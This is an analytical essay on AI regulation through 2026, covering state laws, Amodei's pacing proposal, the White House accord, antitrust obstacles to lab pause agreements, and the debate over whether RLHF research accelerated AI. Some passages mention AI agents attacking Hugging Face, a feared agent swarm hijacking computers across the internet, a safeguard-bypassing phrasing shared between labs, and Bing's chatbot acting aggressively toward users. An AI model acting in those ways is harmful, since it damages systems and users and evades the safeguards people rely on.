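California came closest to a binding American law in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting among other things that it covered only the largest and most expensive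 models.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with European rules instead. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. Illinois went further and required safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and California created a process for approving AI auditors in autumn 2026.

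These laws are the strongest evidence that company promises became rules for everyone. Anthropic counts SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code of practice among the results of its scaling policy, and thezvi credited the policy with spreading the idea, despite sharply criticising version 3.0. But legislators required companies to have a framework and left most of its contents up to them. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, explaining that it wanted to keep the scaling policy focused on the worst risks and that the laws define catastrophic risk differently. thezvi pointed out that this shows a company can write one document for the law and another that it treats as the real one.

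Meanwhile, companies were spending money on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC that Greg Brockman helped fund, campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

AI companies also disagreed about federal law. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield developers from state rules. That summer Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, without federal rules to replace the state ones. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

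By June 2026 the administration had partly reversed itself. Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government early access to advanced models for one month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). According to PPC Land, he had put off signing the 90-day version after objections from industry, including from the investor David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described the weaker order as an important step, according to Fortune (2026). Their praise is weak evidence of which version they wanted, since companies seldom criticise a president who has just signed an order about them.

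That week OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the blueprint's approach as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write state laws into a national framework. Two years earlier OpenAI had opposed California's bill because it came from a state. OpenAI also wrote that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI innovation. Amodei was impatient with the institutions that would have to decide it, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared them to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

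### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Three months later, Amodei went beyond asking for disclosure laws. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

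He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with an antitrust waiver from the government for the parts that competition law might forbid.
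3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would provide the missing evidence about what companies do. The second step would then make slowing down less of a disadvantage for each company, because its rivals would be slowing down too. Anthropic had given the lack of coordination as a reason when it stopped promising to pause alone. Seven months later, Amodei was asking for that coordination.

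Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thought researchers would have learned little about the dangers of later ones. He wrote that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair argument about alignment research, but governments could have used a pause in 2023 to build the testing bodies and pass the laws he was now asking for.

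Rivals responded quickly. Altman agreed with the call for pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. He did not want to wait for legislation (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman*). Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities is a much weaker idea than slowing research, since models used only internally can still help to build their successors. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

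Governments were less receptive to the calls for a slower race from the heads of the leading labs. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI. In the 2010s, Dafoe had worried that governments would start a race if they took AI seriously.

### The White House accord and the position in December 2026

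On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. The companies agreed to have internal controls that monitor models during training and use, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee all three. On turning these steps into law, the text says only that it may make sense "over time", according to Crowell & Moring.

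This was the second time in three years that a president had obtained promises from AI companies in place of a statute. The 2026 accord covers fewer companies but includes auditors, board oversight and deadlines. On 3 December the signatories met officials and agreed to hire an auditor and form their internal teams by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that they would also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

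A voluntary promise can be weaker in practice, as the use of embedded evaluators shows. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun working with such evaluators, but thezvi wrote that neither company gives them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. Government inspectors would raise the same problem, although a law could punish inspectors who leaked secrets and companies that refused them entry.

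Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, proposed laws for Congress to pass, which Stanton (2026) lists in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Developers would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or even a training run. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory, and the law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

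He also proposed a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models. Regulators could extend the wait. The delay would give people time to test the model first.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on itself, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. It sets Anthropic back at least six weeks and no pledge required it, which supports the company's claim that it can be cautious without one. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay, and its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require.

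Amodei wrote that nobody should rely only on large technology companies to regulate themselves, because one company that defects can put the public at risk. He opposed any federal law that would stop states from going further on safety, and wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the rules. OpenAI published its own call for shared safety standards the same day.

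Support from the leading companies removes one obstacle to a law, but its details still matter. Thezvi asked who would audit risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough, since a reluctant company could satisfy a vague requirement with a misleading report. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day the essay was published, so investors did not seem to expect the essay's proposals to hurt the company soon.

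As of December 2026, no federal statute requires all frontier developers to test their models or lets the government stop a dangerous model. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which shares many elements with the accord, and Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, say AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans have "seen the consequences of their inaction" and may be willing to cooperate.

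## Antitrust law and safety agreements between AI companies

The second step of Amodei's plan, in which developers would agree to limit the pace of progress, needs a waiver from competition law. The AI risk community had anticipated this problem for years. Most proposals for easing race dynamics, from the assist clause to a joint pause, involve rivals agreeing to compete less in some respect, which antitrust law exists to prevent. How serious the conflict is depends on what they agree to.

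### What American and European law forbid

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, bans "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A violation also requires an agreement, so a company that decides by itself to delay a model doesn't break Section 1.

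Courts have two ways of deciding whether an agreement is unreasonable. They treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output, as illegal "per se", which means companies can't defend them by explaining why they made them. Courts judge nearly all other agreements by the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Defendants usually win under the rule of reason, so the court's choice of method often decides the case.

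The Justice Department can prosecute per se offences as crimes, and executives have gone to prison for fixing prices. Customers who sue can recover three times what they lost, and each company in the agreement is liable for the whole amount. If an illegal slowdown cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for six months, they would have lost $60 million and could collect $180 million from any one of the companies.

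Congress eased these rules for joint research in 1984 and for joint production in 1993, in what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must judge the ventures it covers by the rule of reason. Partners who notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing and later lose a lawsuit owe only the actual loss, which would be $60 million in the example. But the act doesn't cover agreements that limit a partner's other research, unless the partners need the limit to protect the venture's secrets. Two labs could therefore register a joint project on detecting deception in AI models, but registering it would not protect either lab's promise to stop training its next model.

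The European equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) explains that it applies to any foreign company with customers in the EU, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. European law also distinguishes agreements that restrict competition "by object", which resemble the American per se offences, from those whose harmful effects the authorities must prove. The main difference is that Article 101(3) lets companies defend any agreement, even one that restricts competition by object. They must show that it improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A lab could therefore at least argue for a pause under European law, whereas an American court might refuse to hear the argument. The last condition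 would still be hard to meet if every leading developer joined, and a pause without some of them might not work.

Two cases from the car industry show why authorities are wary of rivals who cooperate for the public good. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers, which had been working together on pollution controls since the 1950s, of agreeing not to compete in developing and fitting them. The companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. Their engineers had met Daimler's to discuss a system for cleaning diesel exhaust, and the companies had agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. In both cases legitimate technical talks turned into an agreement to do less. An AI pause would be meant to increase safety, but officials who hear that competitors are meeting to discuss safety can't know in advance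 whether the companies will agree to do more or less.

### Fourteen proposals under European law

Shin-Shin Hua, an antitrust lawyer, and Haydn Belfield, who worked on catastrophic risk at Cambridge, assessed how fourteen proposals for cooperation between AI companies would fare under Article 101. Companies would ideally accept two of these, the assist clause and the Windfall Clause, early and carry them out only when AI was far more advanced. The others were ways for companies to build trust immediately, through agreements, exchanges of information and common standards.

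Hua and Belfield thought that none of the proposals should raise serious concerns if companies structured them carefully. A company could design an agreement to fall outside the prohibition or rely on the exemption in Article 101(3). They warned that even a remote chance of an investigation could deter companies from cooperating, and that an arrangement with legal problems in Europe would probably have them in the United States too.

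The assist clause needed by far the longest analysis, nearly four times as many pages as the Windfall Clause, because a company keeping it might have to "effectively shut down or fundamentally change" its business, as Hua and Belfield wrote. OpenAI made the promise alone, so it was not an agreement between competitors. The difficulty would arise when a rival accepted the help. The second-best developer would then be agreeing to leave the market and hand its staff and computers to the best one, and competition authorities might well treat that as a merger. Merger law was outside the scope of the article, and Hua and Belfield told readers to check it separately.

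A Windfall Clause interferes less with competition, because a company gives away money it has already earned and can still sell whatever it likes. But Belfield had earlier written an unpublished paper about the antitrust case against the clause, in which he seems to have feared a "tech colossus".

Hua and Belfield acknowledged most of the limits of their optimism. They assumed that competition law should be upheld and that the proposals should succeed, and looked for designs that allowed both. They did not try to establish whether competition law does AI safety more good than harm, or how much companies wanted to cooperate. They did argue that cooperation was feasible, since customers and governments wanted responsible AI and companies could all gain from common safety benchmarks. That argument works for measures that require little sacrifice, but it doesn't explain why a company leading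 the race would stop.

### Sharing a vulnerability

Suppose lab A finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards of most AI models, and warns labs B and C. This is the easiest case under antitrust law. The labs have agreed to share information, but B and C learn only a technical fact about security, not A's prices or product plans. Each lab uses the warning to improve its own product and keeps competing. A court would apply the rule of reason and would have trouble finding any harm to competition.

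American officials have said much the same about ordinary computer security. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint policy statement that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies designed the exchange properly, because such information is usually very technical and unlike prices or business plans.

A's report of a flaw can raise antitrust concerns if it also reveals A's commercial plans. If A writes that it found the flaw in a model planned for March and has delayed the release to June, B learns that it has three more months before it faces a new competitor, and can take its time. If this happens regularly, the security channel becomes a way to coordinate releases. A sensible arrangement leaves out dates and product plans, and may pass reports through an intermediary that removes the company's name. The Frontier Model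 Forum could play this role. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) noted that the public knows very little about how the Forum's members share information, so outsiders cannot tell how carefully they keep commercial details out of their reports.

Antitrust law is a poor excuse for a lab that keeps quiet about a flaw that also threatens its rivals' models.

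### Adopting a common test before release

Suppose five labs agree to run the same test on every new model before release, to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. This is standard-setting, a common practice in many industries. Courts generally judge it by the rule of reason, since common tests let customers compare products. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, lists joint testing first among the forms of cooperation in his 2025 paper because it avoids the blind spots of a single lab. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a version of this that year by running pilot safety evaluations on each other's models.

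A standard can still break the law if it keeps competitors out. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a meeting of the association that writes the American electrical code to block approval of plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they could be sued for it. AI companies could also exclude competitors without intending to. If a common safety test costs $5 million to run, the five labs that wrote it could easily afford it, but a start-up may be unable to sell its model to customers who require a pass. Open membership, published criteria and a cheaper version for small companies would all reduce this risk.

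Failing the test also has to have consequences. If each lab decides for itself what to do when a model fails, antitrust law is hardly a problem, but a lab in a close race may release the model anyway. If the labs agree never to release a model that fails, the test will have far more effect, but the agreement begins to look like a limit on output. Its defenders could argue that it covers only unsafe products and leaves each company free to sell as much as it likes of anything that passes. This argument is respectable under the rule of reason, though nobody has tried it in court for an AI model.

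A safety standard is easier to defend under antitrust law if it sets a minimum. Five labs that agree on a minimum level of testing can still compete to be safer than one another. If they agreed that none would test more than the others, they would be in the same position as the German carmakers.

The European Commission already has something close to a safe harbor for environmental agreements of this kind, but not for AI. Under its 2023 guidelines, companies that set a common sustainability standard are unlikely to break Article 101 if, among other conditions, the process is open to all competitors, nobody is forced to adopt the standard, and each company stays free to go further. These conditions would need very little rewriting to cover an AI safety test.

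### Agreeing to pause training

The hardest case, and the one the AI risk community cared about most, is an agreement among several labs not to train a more capable model for six months. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, wrote that such a pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Limiting output is the standard example of what Section 1 prohibits, and if a court saw the pause that way, it would be illegal per se, regardless of the labs' reasons.

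Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's decision in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) for the rule that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output without further inquiry. The Court did not apply this per se rule in the case itself, which concerned a limit on how many college football games could be televised, because teams can't offer a sport at all unless they agree on some restraints. It instead struck down the limit under the rule of reason. Labs could try to argue that they also need to agree on some restraints, but the comparison is weak, because a football team needs an opponent and a lab can build a model without anyone else's agreement.

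Winning that first argument might not help the labs much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition is good for the country, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was dangerous in its own case. A court that followed this precedent closely would let the labs argue that a pause helps competition, but not that it saves lives.

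Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. An engineer's client can hire a second engineer to check the plans, and building codes and lawsuits punish bad work, but Askell and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that these pressures are much weaker for AI. However, the engineers also said that the public could not protect itself, and the Court in effect answered that this was a matter for legislators.

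The labs' antitrust risk depends on the agreement's design. Felstead discusses a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its lab stops work on it and notifies the others, which then stop work on similar models. Researchers investigate the danger and find a remedy, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The table compares the scheme's several versions with a pause required by law.

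| Design | Do competitors agree with one another? | Antitrust risk | Weakness as a safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides alone whether to pause, under public pressure | No | Low | A lab that pauses may simply lose its place to one that doesn't |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Indirectly | Moderate | Every important lab has to sign |
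| The labs sign a pause agreement | Yes | High, perhaps illegal per se | Needs a way to check compliance and punish cheating |
| A statute requires developers to stop at a set threshold | No, they obey a law | Very low | Congress has to pass it |

The auditor is a clever workaround, but it may not be enough to solve the antitrust problem. Felstead thinks one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work, much as it would under a direct agreement. A US appeals court considered a similar pattern in 2015, when it upheld a ruling that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, though each publisher had signed a separate contract with Apple. The deciding factor was that each had signed on the understanding that the others would.

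The features that would make a pause work would also prove that the labs had made an illegal agreement. According to earlier models of the race, promises to be careful hold better when somebody checks them and violators face a penalty. But a clause on inspections and penalties would show a court exactly who agreed to what. A vague understanding among executives would be harder to challenge in court, but it would do little to slow anyone down.

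### Guidance withdrawn and guidance proposed

For 24 years, companies had official guidance on how to cooperate legally. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaborations among competitors, which accepted that "competitors sometimes need to collaborate" (quoted in Felstead's 2025 paper). The guidelines described two safety zones. The agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration whose members together had no more than 20% of the market, or a research collaboration if at least three independent rivals could do comparable work.

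The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. The FTC approved the withdrawal by three votes to two, and Andrew Ferguson, who later became its chair, voted against it. The withdrawal made lawyers more cautious about every kind of cooperation, but neither safety zone would have covered an AI pause. Both excluded agreements that were illegal per se. A pause also could not have met the requirement to leave three comparable rivals working outside the agreement, because a pause is only worth having if it includes nearly all the leading developers.

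In 2024 Anthropic told a US government agency that regulators should issue guidance on which kinds of safety coordination between AI companies were allowed. This was two years before the dispute over Amodei's essay, so Anthropic did not invent the concern for that dispute.

Felstead's 2025 paper surveys ways to provide that clarity for joint testing, sharing accident reports, pooling computing power for safety work, agreed pauses and other forms of cooperation. He proposed that Congress pass new protections for them, modeled on existing laws on information sharing and joint research, and that the agencies publish guidance under their existing powers. He argued that this would help even if the companies' fears were exaggerated, since the mere possibility of legal action can deter cooperation.

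Early in 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance on collaboration. Several respondents wanted the agencies to protect safety cooperation between AI labs. In June, Felstead wrote that the new guidelines should address safety concretely, including when the agencies would judge a pause by the rule of reason instead of condemning it outright. He thought the cleanest solution was for Congress to require developers to stop at defined thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but he considered this the least likely outcome in the near term.

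Felstead does not want a general exemption. AI is already a concentrated industry, and he thinks suspicion of agreements among competitors is well founded, so any safe harbor would need conditions that prevent companies from using safety as cover for collusion. He leaves the details to others, but the earlier cases suggest some conditions. Companies could share test results and accident reports but not prices, customer information or launch plans. A safe harbor could require them to file the agreement with the government and admit any developer that accepts the same terms. It could also expire after a year or two, so the companies would have to explain why they still needed it.

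Guidelines, however well drafted, only tell companies what the two federal agencies intend to do. State attorneys general can still sue, as Felstead points out, and so can customers. This limitation became important within weeks of Amodei's essay.

### The waiver dispute of autumn 2026

Amodei acknowledged the legal problem in the essay. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that he said it would help if the US government mediated talks between labs "or at least" enabled them. He wrote that the government would not have to take part, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

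Altman saw less need for a waiver. He welcomed the idea of a federal framework, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, he wrote that OpenAI did not believe it had to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting to give the public more confidence. The two men may have disagreed less than it seemed, and each was probably right about the measure he was discussing. Altman had just promised to admit outside evaluators, which a company can do alone without breaking antitrust law. Amodei wanted the waiver for limits on the pace of progress, which the labs would have to agree on.

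The request met immediate opposition. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, citing The Hill, reported that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies were asking whether a waiver would strengthen the largest AI developers. The objectors included Ferguson, by then chair of the FTC, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere. Cohere would have to compete with whatever the exempted companies agreed, so Gomez had an interest in the outcome, as did everyone who supported the waiver. But Cohere had published joint safety practices with OpenAI and AI21 Labs in 2022, so Gomez is hard to dismiss as an opponent of cooperation.

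By October the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. The Trump administration accused them of "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Koenig described the exemption they wanted as "broad", whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one. Perhaps the companies asked for more in private, or perhaps any exemption that allowed a coordinated slowdown looked broad to outsiders. A waiver that covered only conversations would not be enough for Amodei's plan, since the labs would also have to act on what they discussed.

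The Justice Department offered to meet the companies. It can also issue a formal business review letter, saying whether it intends to challenge a plan a company has described in writing. In 2000, for example, it told an electricity research institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan to exchange information about cyber threats. Such a letter would reassure a company's lawyers more than a meeting would, but it would not stop a customer from suing.

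### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four customers who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the four companies agreed to slow down and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. They asked a federal court in northern California to let them represent all paying subscribers in the country.

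*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint is based on the companies' own public statements. The plaintiffs allege that Amodei proposed coordination on 12 September and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis confirmed their agreement the same day. They also cite Amodei's remark about the waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait for one. They date the start of the coordination to July, when many lab employees and some lab leaders signed the open letter about "intense competitive pressure".

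The plaintiffs accept that AI may have to develop more slowly for safety, but call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that substitutes collective restraint for each company's own responsibility. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They object to competitors who, in the words of the complaint, "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is the principle of the engineers' case.

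The evidence of an agreement looks weak. Musk's "Dario is right" is an opinion about an essay, and he later said that research was unlikely to slow. The July letter asked the US government for help, and the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that companies do not break antitrust law by jointly asking the government to act. Amodei's mention of a waiver suggests he thought the companies had not yet agreed on limits and could not do so without permission. The plaintiffs can reply that Amodei knew the plan was legally doubtful and that his rivals endorsed it within hours. Altman's refusal to wait helps them more, because it can be read as a decision to go ahead regardless.

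Proving harm would be difficult too. A subscriber who pays for an AI model in September gets the model that exists then, so the plaintiffs would have to show that a better one would have reached them sooner without the agreement. They would also have to separate the agreement's effect from that of OpenAI's security failures, which gave the company its own reasons to pause. American courts accept that customers can be harmed when rivals agree to innovate less, but estimating the damages for a product that did not exist would be largely guesswork.

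The case had moved only a little by December. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to move its part of the dispute from the court to arbitration by a private tribunal. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let the company split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The court has not decided whether any of the companies broke the law, and the subscribers are still only a proposed class.

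### The exemption in the defence bill

Congress had been working on an exemption before Amodei asked for one. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence policy bill earlier in the year. Congress passes this bill every year, so legislators use it for measures that might never pass alone. Gold's headline uses only the word "sought", however, and the exemption's place in the bill was evidently not certain.

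On 10 November, Defense Daily's *Industry Groups 'Urge' Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction* reported that the House and Senate were still aiming for a negotiated final version of the bill. By 1 December, members of Congress were trying to add stricter AI chip export controls to the bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The exemption was therefore not yet law at the start of December, and there is no public confirmation that negotiators kept it. If they dropped it, its supporters would have to start again in the new Congress.

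Unlike agency guidance, an exemption written by Congress could also bar lawsuits by customers and states. It would probably not end the subscribers' case, since a new exemption normally covers only what companies do after it passes.

### Obstacle or excuse?

Some of the labs' behaviour suggests that antitrust law is a convenient excuse for not slowing down. The law has never stopped a lab from slowing down alone. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, its argument was about losing ground to rivals, not antitrust law. No lab paused when the Future of Life Institute asked them all to in 2023. Felstead, who takes the legal problem more seriously than most, attributes this to the labs' lack of trust in one another.

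The companies' lobbying weakens the antitrust excuse even more. A law that required every developer to meet the same safety rules would remove most of the antitrust problem, and California nearly enacted one in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. A company can have good reasons to dislike a particular bill, but it can't credibly oppose binding rules and then say that only the lack of legal permission prevents cooperation. Anthropic's position is more consistent, since it came to mildly favour that bill and has since asked Congress for stronger legislation.

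On the other hand, the lawsuit arrived in less than a week, before the companies had signed anything. Even a weak case costs money, lets the plaintiffs' lawyers demand internal documents, and shows executives that a friendly reply to a rival's essay may be used in a complaint. The federal government has used antitrust powers against a public-spirited agreement before. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emission limits than Washington wanted. It dropped the inquiry a few months later without bringing a case, but any company considering a promise that the White House disliked would have noticed. A general counsel would not rely on the tolerance of an administration that describes the AI companies' request as an attempt to shut out competitors.

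The antitrust risk is concentrated in the agreement that matters most, a binding pause with inspections and penalties, and a careful lawyer would be right to advise labs against signing one. Labs can share vulnerabilities and run common tests with fairly little legal risk, so it is fair to blame them if they don't.

Even if the law allowed the labs to agree to a pause, they might not sign. They would still need a way to measure progress, proof that the others had stopped, and some answer to developers in China, whom an American exemption would not bring into the agreement. Some resistance would also come from investors, whatever the law allowed, because they have paid for growth and a pause would delay it. An exemption would remove only one obstacle, and probably not the largest.

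The labs could strengthen their case without waiting for Congress by drafting the agreement they say they want, including its thresholds, inspections and end date, and submitting it to the Justice Department for a business review letter. A refusal would show that the law is an obstacle, and legislators would know what to change. None of the labs appears to have published such a draft, so nobody outside the companies knows what they would use the waiver for.

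## Did working with the companies speed up AI?

By 2026 the heads of several labs were asking for help to slow AI down. Critics of the company strategy think the AI risk community had helped to speed it up. They argue that the community's research turned language models into products people wanted, that its members supplied the companies with talent, that its approval made the companies respectable, and that some of its members founded Anthropic, a new competitor. If this is right, the strategy left less time for safety research and for governments to act.

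### Research that made the models usable

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, compared practical alignment work to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, arguing that nobody would build bombs that exploded at random. He thought that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, the abusive chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016, newspapers would still be mentioning AI only briefly on their inside pages.

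Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, wrote that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely. He had in mind techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT. He added that he desperately hoped he was wrong. His argument depends on his view that the greatest danger is the power AI gives to whoever uses it, for example to design a virus, and he expects armies and criminals to adapt the companies' techniques. Someone who worries more about AI escaping human control should see more benefit in alignment research than he does.

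Two months after ChatGPT's release, Paul Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that researchers have to get a basic method working before they can study harder ones, such as having AI assistants help people judge a model's answers. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to had thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He also thought RLHF had mattered little commercially up to then, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He argued that holding RLHF back would have hidden how capable the models were, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later.

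In a footnote added later, Christiano made a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, but outside the top ten. He guessed that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. These last two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

A commenter on Christiano's post found this hard to believe, because RLHF seemed to be almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT brought in roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI, an increase of 2% to 5% on an estimated 2023 total of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano thought that increase might bring AGI one or two weeks closer, and guessed one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release as a whole. The commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks,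 reasoning that the new money was aimed more directly at AGI and that the release might have started a race between Microsoft and Google.

So even the critic in this exchange put the speedup at months. But both sides were guessing in early 2023, when nobody could know how long the investment boom would last, and RLHF accounted for only part of ChatGPT's effect.

How large a part RLHF played is also disputed. Christiano compared two versions of an OpenAI model, one trained on answers that people had rated highly and a later one trained with RLHF, and thought the difference was modest. Other commenters warned that the two might also have been trained on different data. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was apparently trained without RLHF and behaved aggressively towards users in February 2023. Someone replied that earlier OpenAI and Google models, also trained without RLHF,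 did not share one of Bing's obvious faults, so Microsoft may just have trained its chatbot badly.

### Would others have done it within a year or two?

Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually. He also thought the public would soon have found out how good language models had become, probably when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT, which is a good reason to think that OpenAI would have caused the same excitement in another way, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened without OpenAI.

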